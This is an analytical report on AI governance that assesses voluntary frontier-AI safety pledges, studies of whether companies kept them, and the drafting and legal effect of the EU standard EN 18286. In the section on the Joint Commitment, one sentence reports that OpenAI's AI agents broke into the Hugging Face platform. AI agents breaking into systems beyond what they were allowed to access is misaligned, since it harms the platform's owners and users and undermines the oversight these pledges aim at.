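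Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord's text, but neither company signed it, as Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. All six signatories are American, so the accord covers no Chinese or European developer.

One of the signatories also wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. A company that drafts its own pledge knows what is feasible, but it can also leave out whatever it would rather not do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*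 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, so to that extent a company could comply without changing anything.

Zuckerberg defended the text as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". This is a reasonable argument for a loose pledge, because a demanding one with two signatories might achieve less than a mild one with six. The accord also states that it may make sense over time to turn the four steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers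 would reduce the risks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, although Trump said about ten people would join a committee to watch over it.

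The promise to "empower" an internal team, for example, is hard to check. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models, months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If that is right, staff saw the problem but couldn't make the company act on it. A checkable version would give the team a specific power, such as the right to delay a release until the board has heard its objection.

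### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the White House published dates that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

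These dates make the accord much easier to check, and they were set about nine weeks after the signing, far faster than Congress could have passed a statute. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, publish a roadmap that stretches over years, write undemanding internal standards, and try but fail to find a date for its board committee. It could then truthfully report that it had met every deadline, even though nobody had audited anything.

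It is also odd that each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, since an auditor needs criteria to check the company against. There may be a good reason for this, as an experienced auditor could point out which draft standards are too vague to audit. But an auditor who helps write the standards will find it awkward to criticise them later.

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the dates as binding, but also reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. The dates aren't legally binding. A better version would add a date, such as 30 June 2027, by which the auditor must deliver a signed report to the task force and the company must publish a summary. Auditors might object that a fixed date would rush them, so the pledge could allow the first report, still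 due on that date, to be incomplete if it lists what the auditor hasn't yet examined.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's coverage that month, signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips outside testing can say that it judged testing inappropriate. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, because once an incident becomes public, other signatories will know whether they received a warning.

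The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III had called two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text, and signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles commit developers to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control. They also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They may influence how executives talk about their work, but it is hard to imagine an outsider proving that a company had not been prudent enough.

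Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five pledges open to companies. The other large developers each missed at least one. Microsoft did not sign the September accord but joined the Paris Call weeks later, while Google and Meta signed the accord but did not join the Paris Call. This makes it hard to treat a missing signature as proof that a company doesn't care about safety. No single pledge since Seoul has covered all of the biggest American developers.

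The table applies the five tests to each of the arrangements.

| Pledge | Named act | Date | Observable result | Named checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Some, such as rewards for reporting flaws; others are vague | None | Public reports on models; little else | None | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | The framework, but not whether staff follow it | None | None |
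| Federal review, Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Give the government early access; no company has to | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with no minimum | None for the public | The federal government | None |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026, with the December dates) | Hire an auditor, form a team, write standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; none for finishing an audit | The roadmap | An auditor that the company hires | None announced |
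| Paris Call (November 2026) | Share alerts about serious incidents; test "where appropriate" | None | Alerts, for those who receive them | None reported | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | None; broad principles | None reported | None reported | None reported | Unclear |

The six arrangements are weakest in the last column. Drafters have become somewhat better at naming specific actions and setting deadlines, but none of the arrangements specifies a definite consequence for a company that misses a commitment.

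### Scoring companies on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on research into societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

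The researchers then scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They relied on what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence.

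Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so this result is decent but unimpressive. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments. If two people who have studied a commitment closely can't agree on whether a company kept it, the company's own staff probably can't either.

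The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Being a big developer with staff who write safety documents may matter more than having signed early. Inflection signed in July but scored just 36.7%, while the other six July signatories averaged 74.4% and were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group.

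| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported their models' capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
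| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered all the kinds of risk that the commitment lists |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
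| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives 17%, which counts the data company Palantir as zero, while its results table gives 23%, which counts Palantir as having full marks. The September group's 44.6% average uses Palantir's higher score and would fall to 43.3% with the lower one. Protecting model weights ranks last either way.

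### Which promises companies keep

Most of the promises that companies visibly kept also served their own interests. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which doubles as advertising. Fifteen listed uses that they considered inappropriate, which may help a company blame the customer when something goes wrong. All 16 also joined an information-sharing forum, which requires little of them. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Only five companies reported safety evaluations, which can embarrass a company or delay a launch.

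The study's evidence for this pattern is weaker than it seems. Companies publicise what makes them look good, so researchers who read only company documents would find much the same pattern even if every company had kept every promise equally well. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so developers have a strong reason of their own to protect them from theft, yet this commitment scored lowest. Many developers probably protect their weights but say little about how.

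The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is better evidence, because researchers could measure what companies did as well as what they published. The programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. The two cases make it likely that AI companies keep promises that benefit them more reliably than promises that mainly protect people outside the company, though nobody has yet shown this for AI.

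### Whether silence means a broken promise

Companies can fairly object that a missing document doesn't prove a breach. With one exception, the 2023 commitments didn't require them to publish anything, and a company may have kept a promise without telling the public. Wang and colleagues accept this but defend their method on the grounds that companies made these promises publicly, said they supported transparency, and could raise their scores by disclosing more.

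A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence of a breach when companies that keep the promise are more likely to say so. Suppose that, of 1,000 companies that promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, half keep the promise and half break it, and those that break it never claim otherwise. Nearly all the companies that keep it will advertise the reward, because a secret reward attracts no reports. If 95% do, 25 companies that kept the promise stay silent along with the 500 that broke it, so about 95% of the silent companies are in breach.

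Now suppose that the promise is to guard model weights, and that only 30% of the companies that keep it describe their security in public. Then 350 companies that keep the promise stay silent, along with the 500 that break it. About 59% of the silent companies are in breach, which is not much more than the 50% an observer would have assumed before looking. These figures are invented, but they show why the eight zeros for rewarding outside reports are stronger evidence of a broken promise than the zeros for protecting weights.

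Public reporting is the exception, because the companies promised to publish, and a company that doesn't publish has broken that promise. The commitment required each company to report on its models, including its safety evaluations, but the researchers could find no published evaluations from eleven of the sixteen companies. Some of the eleven may have owed no report because they had no model powerful enough for the commitment to cover, but the objection doesn't work for the others.

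Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for steps that companies described and couldn't look inside the companies to check them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies assess themselves even more generously. Salesforce counted its existing rewards programme towards its commitment, but the researchers gave it no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

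Drafters can avoid most of this argument by making disclosure part of the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that each signatory publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Where publication would help attackers, a company can disclose that a safeguard exists without explaining how it works, as Anthropic did with its programme for detecting insider threats. A company can also give the details to a checker in confidence, as American nuclear operators do in their peer reviews. The choice of checker then matters a great deal, because the public has to take the checker's word.

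### What company scorecards can measure

Several groups now score AI companies regularly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose about their models, the data and computing power used to build them, and the models' use in society. Because the index measures disclosure, scorers don't have to interpret a company's silence, but a company could score well by openly describing poor safety practices.

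The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a panel of outside experts instead of yes-or-no indicators for its AI Safety Index. The panel reads the evidence on each company and gives it a letter grade. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+. Experts can judge quality, whereas a checklist would give two companies the same point for publishing a safety framework, even if one framework has strict thresholds and the other has almost none. But a different panel might have given different grades, and the experts still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, so they can grade a testing policy without knowing whether the company follows it.

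Scorecards also can't force companies to change, so their effect depends on who uses them. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study of an older index, which the group Ranking Digital Rights has used since 2015 to score technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information that helped their movements. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the companies behaved better.

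A scorecard for the Joint Commitment could begin with the six roadmaps due on 31 December 2026, because announcing a roadmap is the only one of the five December steps that a company can't take in private.

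## Drafting a technical standard in a standards body

The Joint Commitment went from one executive's idea to six signatures in about a week. EN 18286, the first European standard written for the AI Act, took more than three years, from the European Commission's request in May 2023 to publication in July 2026. Some of that time went on steps that the Joint Commitment's drafters skipped, such as inviting and answering public comments.

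EN 18286 is for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act defines these systems largely by their use. A code of practice covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots instead, but a committee that tried to write a precise standard for frontier models would face most of the same difficulties.

### From request to publication

A European standard can start with a proposal from a national standards body or a request from the Commission, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse. For AI standards, their joint committee, JTC 21, then assigns the drafting to a working group of experts, and a project editor manages the text.

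Suppose an early draft contains the sentence "The provider shall test its system regularly." In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company that never tests would not comply. An expert from a consumer group objects that "regularly" could mean once a decade and proposes every six months. A manufacturer answers that six months is too often for a product that hardly changes and too seldom for one that changes weekly. The editor suggests "at planned intervals that reflect the risk". Everyone can accept this wording, although two auditors might interpret it differently.

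An expert who can't accept the editor's answer can file a reconsideration request, and the group then has to discuss the point again. The draft on risk management drew more than 400 of these requests, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps produce for the committee.

When the working group has finished, the Commission checks the draft against the AI Act. In the public enquiry that follows, each national standards body makes the draft available in its own country, collects comments and casts a vote. People can comment without belonging to a standards body. The working group then reviews the comments and prepares a final text for the formal vote. By then it is too late to reopen the argument about six months, because technical comments normally wait for a later amendment or revision.

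Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, a text counts as ratified one month after the organisation circulates a positive result. National bodies then adopt it unchanged. Estonia's version of EN 18286, for example, took effect on 3 August 2026.

ISO and IEC follow a similar process, with a vote on each new project and then several rounds of drafts and ballots. The European and international committees can also work on one text together, as they are doing with ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging.

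### Who is in the room and how they vote

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and observers came from Japan and Canada. Most experts join through a national standards body. EU law recognises a separate role for organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups, and the small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

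Working groups aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any significant interest. This doesn't require unanimity, so a group can overrule a lone expert, but a whole industry or several national delegations can hold up a text for months if they keep objecting.

In the public enquiry and the formal vote, by contrast, the national bodies vote as countries. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough members, and those members must represent enough of the population. Twenty small countries could meet the first requirement but fail the second if Germany, France and Italy voted no.

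For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second tally that counts only members from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. If the two tallies disagree, the second one decides. British experts can therefore help write a standard for the AI Act, but British votes can't get it adopted if the second tally rejects it.

### How EN 18286 got through

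The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, with delivery due in April 2025. The EU didn't publish the AI Act until July 2024, so for 14 months the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. A new request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start that same month, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if they had arrived on time.

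By October 2025 the committee was on course to miss another deadline. At a meeting on 14–16 October, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards agreed on an exceptional package of measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, the committee could publish it without a formal vote and address the comments in the next version.

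EN 18286 was the first draft to reach the enquiry, on 30 October 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that it failed when voting closed in January, because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too little of the population. The draft also received 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each one, and the group met in London for five days in March to settle the disputes.

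Because the enquiry had failed, the committee couldn't use its new shortcut and had to put the revised text to a formal vote. The vote ran from 14 May to 11 June 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *dnaSRPS EN 18286:2026* (2026). The text passed, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July, which fits the one-month wait for ratification. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, so companies that follow it now have the presumption of conformity.

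The failed enquiry is a good argument for keeping both votes. If slightly more countries had voted yes in January, the committee could have published the draft with all 1,288 comments unanswered. Some were probably trivial, but the national bodies evidently thought others justified a no vote. Skipping the later steps would have saved at most about five months out of more than three years.

### Where the other drafts stand

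The rest of the programme is further behind. The table gives the latest stage reported for each of the main drafts. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Draft | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026; no later stage reported |
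| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | German public enquiry closed on 15 July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still in development in July 2026 |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the logging draft reached its enquiry more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft was eight months late. The Commission had reviewed an earlier cybersecurity draft and listed improvements the text needed before it could support the Act, so the drafters rewrote it thoroughly.

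Robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and unexpected inputs, is the hardest to trace. In February 2026 a single draft covered robustness and accuracy. It was part two of a "trustworthiness framework", and part one covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July the committee had split up part one and given part two's number to transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists no robustness draft among the committee's major projects, but the list is only a selection, so the work may be continuing under another number.

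These gaps matter even to a company that already follows EN 18286, because the standards depend on each other. The version that went to enquiry referred readers to the risk-management standard, which was still a working draft, for more about fundamental rights.

### Why drafting takes so long

Some of the delay comes from trying to reach consensus. JTC 21 has nearly 200 participants, who work on everything from medical devices to children's rights, and each has good reasons to object to wording that would suit the others.

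The experts also have other jobs. Their employers may pay for their time, but the committee can't make them meet deadlines. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat said instead that interest in the work had brought in many experts who were new to drafting standards. Both explanations could be right, because few people know both how to attack a neural network and how to write a requirement that an auditor can check.

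Unsettled science makes it even harder to agree on how much risk is acceptable. According to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards body DIN, the risk-management draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level. This leaves the most important number to the provider, but it was probably the only version that could have reached an enquiry in 2026.

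Drafts also go through a round of legal review. The Commission's checklist covers whether a draft is consistent with EU law, whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. Under the checklist, drafters should also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. This is difficult when the law uses a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy", because drafters have to make the phrase precise without appearing to interpret it. They must also add an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it supports.

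According to the checklist, requirements on a product's design and properties are preferable to requirements on the company that makes it. But the AI Act requires a quality management system, which concerns the company, so EN 18286 could hardly have avoided setting requirements on the company.

The Commission used to rely on outside consultants for these reviews and often discovered serious faults only at the end. For AI, its own staff check every requested standard before the public enquiry. The early check slows each draft but makes the Commission less likely to reject a standard after years of work.

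### What the delay cost

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply once standards and other support were available, and by set dates at the latest. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates. The duties for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, moved to August 2028.

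Supporters of the postponement had a strong practical case. In August 2026 the Commission hadn't cited any standards for the Act. A hospital-software company would have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant, and a regulator could have disagreed after the product was on sale. That risk might have driven small companies out of the market, since they are less able than large ones to hire lawyers to manage it.

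The opposing view is that the delay only gained time and left the public less protected in the meantime. Harmonised standards are optional, so the legal duties could have applied without them, as duties in many other laws do. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 can still use discrimination and data-protection law, but can't rely on the Act's requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies on the committee may also be in no hurry to finish a standard if the legal duties are postponed until it is ready.

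The Commission could have written common specifications or issued guidance to fill the gaps. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to write specifications but might issue guidance, which would have helped companies without giving them the same legal certainty.

On balance, some postponement was hard to avoid by the summer of 2026, and fixed dates were better than the Commission's original idea, which would have left companies unsure how long before the backstop dates their duties would begin. But 16 months may not be enough. EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its enquiry ended. If the risk-management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in about August 2027, and companies will have four months to apply it before December. The dataset standard, which hadn't reached its enquiry by July, may well miss the December date.

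### Shortcuts and what they give up

The small drafting group that CEN and CENELEC approved in October 2025 makes it easier to produce a coherent text, because a few people can settle disagreements faster than a large group. The other experts see the draft only for information and final comments, when the basic approach is much harder to change. The boards tried to limit this problem by choosing people already active in the committee and keeping the public enquiry.

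Skipping the formal vote may also become more common outside AI. Under new rules described in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee has six weeks after a successful enquiry to choose between publication and a formal vote. If it doesn't reply, publication goes ahead. Skipping the vote makes sense for a routine standard with few comments, but less sense for a contested AI standard, because comments left for the next version may concern the people whom the first version fails to protect.

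A committee can also publish a technical specification, a less formal document for fields where the technology is still changing or experts can't yet agree on a full standard. It doesn't need a public enquiry. JTC 21 is preparing two, one on tools for handling ethical issues and one on training organisations in AI ethics. A technical specification isn't a European standard, so it can't become a harmonised standard or bring the presumption of conformity. It is a reasonable way to try out a new test method before anyone's legal position depends on the method.

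In 2025, NIST in the United States started a pilot project to speed up the beginning of the process. Its staff write "zero drafts" with public input, then hand them to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included documentation for datasets and models, and methods for testing AI. The standards body still follows its usual procedure and may change any part of the draft.

A zero draft gives a committee a text to start from, and people outside the committee can contribute without travelling to its meetings. But whoever writes first has an advantage, because later participants tend to argue about the existing wording and overlook what is missing. NIST has no product to sell, but other delegations in an international committee may be wary of a text from the US government. A zero draft also wouldn't have helped much with the 1,288 comments on EN 18286, which came near the end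 of the process.

The Commission wants to change the European system more broadly. On 7 October 2026 it proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which it expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists its main elements:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
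- wider use of technical specifications written outside the official European bodies
- interim documents that companies could use to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is unfinished
- a role for other standards organisations when the work is urgent or highly specialised.

The target average of four years would do little to speed up AI standards. EN 18286 is widely called late, yet it took three years and two months from the first request to publication. An AI standard requested today and delivered in four years would arrive at the end of 2030.

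Interim documents could make a bigger difference. If the proposal had been law in early 2026, companies might have been able to use a draft of EN 18286 to prepare for August. But that draft had just failed to win enough national support, and any company that used it would have had to change its procedures a few months later. An interim document would be safer if it had to pass an enquiry first and expired on a fixed date. Wider use of outside specifications has a similar problem, because an industry group can write quickly partly by leaving out the people who would object.

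Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on the proposal. Most of the current AI drafts should be finished before the proposal could help them.

### Industry's weight in the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public.

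The Commission replied that industry's central role was reasonable because companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It pointed to a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

That survey isn't enough to settle the question. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 responded, and the newsletter that reported the survey warned that the sample might not be representative. If just over half of the respondents came from outside industry and all 49 non-respondents worked for companies, outsiders would make up about 38% of eligible participants. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with industrial clients. And a count of people doesn't show who has time to write drafts, though much of the influence comes from writing them.

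Taking part in drafting requires a lot of staff time, which is expensive. A single year's work on these standards included a four-day meeting in Copenhagen, a three-day workshop in Delft and the five days in London, with many more sessions online. A large technology company can assign an engineer to this for months as a routine expense, but for a small charity the same commitment might take up most of one employee's year. Reading a draft can also cost money. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of the risk-management draft from €173.40, although some national bodies let people read drafts online for free during an enquiry.

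EU grants cover part of the difference. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000, while Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million through a different kind of grant. This money pays for work on standards of every kind, from toys to batteries. The Commission says the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, but accepts that long procedures, expense and a lack of specialist skills still hold these groups back. Children's rights and equality groups also take part in JTC 21, but without the same recognised status.

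### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't easily check who has influence, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that take part. Under their code of conduct, participants also should not reveal who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent. The members' list on the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Even the Commission said it had no record of the experts' affiliations.

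There are arguments for some of this secrecy. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a test doesn't work, or to disagree with an employer's public position, if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. Standards bodies also sell their documents and don't want to give away the drafts. Neither reason justifies hiding who employs the people writing texts with legal effects. The committee could publish a list of participants and their employers while keeping individual remarks confidential.

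The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes part of the law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission argues that this applies only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

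Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced this part of the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

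The ombudsman therefore rejected the claim that the Commission had acted improperly, but gave the complainant some support on what it should do next. An ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Commission doesn't run CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations. It has some influence over them because it helps to fund them and decides which standards to request and cite. The October 2026 proposal would go further by writing transparency and participation duties into law, and it would give the public free access to the finished standards. For the AI Act's first standards, the most useful step would be to publish the names of the experts' employers now, while several of the drafts can still be changed.

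## Giving a published standard legal effect

EN 18286 gave the companies that followed it no legal advantage for the first three months after its adoption. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation did not alter the standard's text, but it changed who has to prove what when an authority questions a company's quality management.

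Legislatures elsewhere use other methods, and courts and government buyers can give weight to a standard without a new law. The table compares how these methods affect a company that knows about the relevant standard and decides not to follow it.

| Device | Who has to prove what | What happens to a company that ignores the standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | An authority must show that a company following it still breaks the law | Nothing automatic; it must show compliance in its own way |
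| EU common specifications | The same | It must justify its own solution as at least equivalent |
| US state safe harbour or defence | The company must prove that it followed a recognised framework | It loses the defence, but the other side must still prove a violation |
| Condition in a government contract | The company must satisfy the buyer | It can lose the contract, and a false claim of compliance can bring a fraud case |
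| Evidence of reasonable care in court | The injured person must prove carelessness, and either side can cite the standard | A jury may count it against the company |
| Chinese mandatory standard (GB) | The regulator must show that the product falls short of the standard | It may not sell the product |
| Chinese recommended standard (GB/T) | This depends on the law or contract that refers to it | Nothing, unless a law, a contract or the company's own public claim refers to it |

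### The presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the AI Act grants high-risk systems the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a national authority doubts that the company tests it properly. If the company follows EN 18286, it can show the authority its records, and the authority then has to find evidence that the procedures still fall short of the Act. A rival that doesn't follow the standard has to explain from scratch why its own procedures are good enough, which will probably mean higher legal costs even if it is just as careful.

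Standards can also save a manufacturer the cost of an outside assessment. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No manufacturer can meet that condition while the standards on subjects such as risk management and datasets are unfinished.

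### What EN 18286 covers

Two articles of the Act matter most for EN 18286. Article 17 lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must include, and Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on sale. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the clause headings from the standard's October 2025 draft, and they closely match most of these duties.

| Duty in the AI Act | Clause in the 2025 draft | What the clause can't settle |
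|---|---|---|
| Design control, testing and validation: Article 17(1)(b)–(d) | 8.3, 8.4 | Whether the system is accurate enough |
| Data management: Article 17(1)(f) | 8.5 | Whether the training data are good enough |
| Risk management: Article 17(1)(g) | 8.1 | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents: Article 17(1)(h)–(i) | 9.4, 9.5 | Whether the company reported a particular incident |
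| Record-keeping: Article 17(1)(k) | 4.5 | Whether the records are true |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff: Article 17(1)(m) | 5.3 | Whether they do their jobs |
| Technical documentation: Article 11 | 8.7 | Whether the system described in the documents meets the Act |

The standard's Annex ZA lists the duties that its clauses cover, and the presumption can't extend beyond them. Some parts of the two articles also depend on other texts. A small company providing simplified documentation under Article 11 must use the Commission's form. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following financial rules on internal governance.

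The hiring-software company could therefore follow every procedure in EN 18286 and still break the law. It might test each version, record the results and name a manager to approve them, and the software might still reject qualified applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones. EN 18286 doesn't cover the Act's requirements on data and accuracy, so an authority could enforce them without having to overcome a presumption that the company meets them.

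Article 40 also has a gap. It grants the presumption for Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 11, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendments added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission has cited a standard that is mainly about Article 17. Legislators and the Commission therefore seem to think the presumption covers Article 17, and a company would have a good argument that it does. But no court will have reason to decide the point before the duties begin in December 2027.

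### Common specifications and the objections to them

If a harmonised standard doesn't arrive, the Commission can sometimes write the technical requirements itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* page gives the conditions. The Commission must first have asked a European standards organisation for a standard, and the request must then have failed in one of these ways:

- no organisation accepted it
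- the standard missed its deadline
- the standard doesn't deal well enough with fundamental rights
- the standard doesn't match the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference "within a reasonable period". The late dataset standard probably meets the first condition, but the second is debatable because the Act doesn't define a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum and put its draft specifications to a committee of national representatives. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

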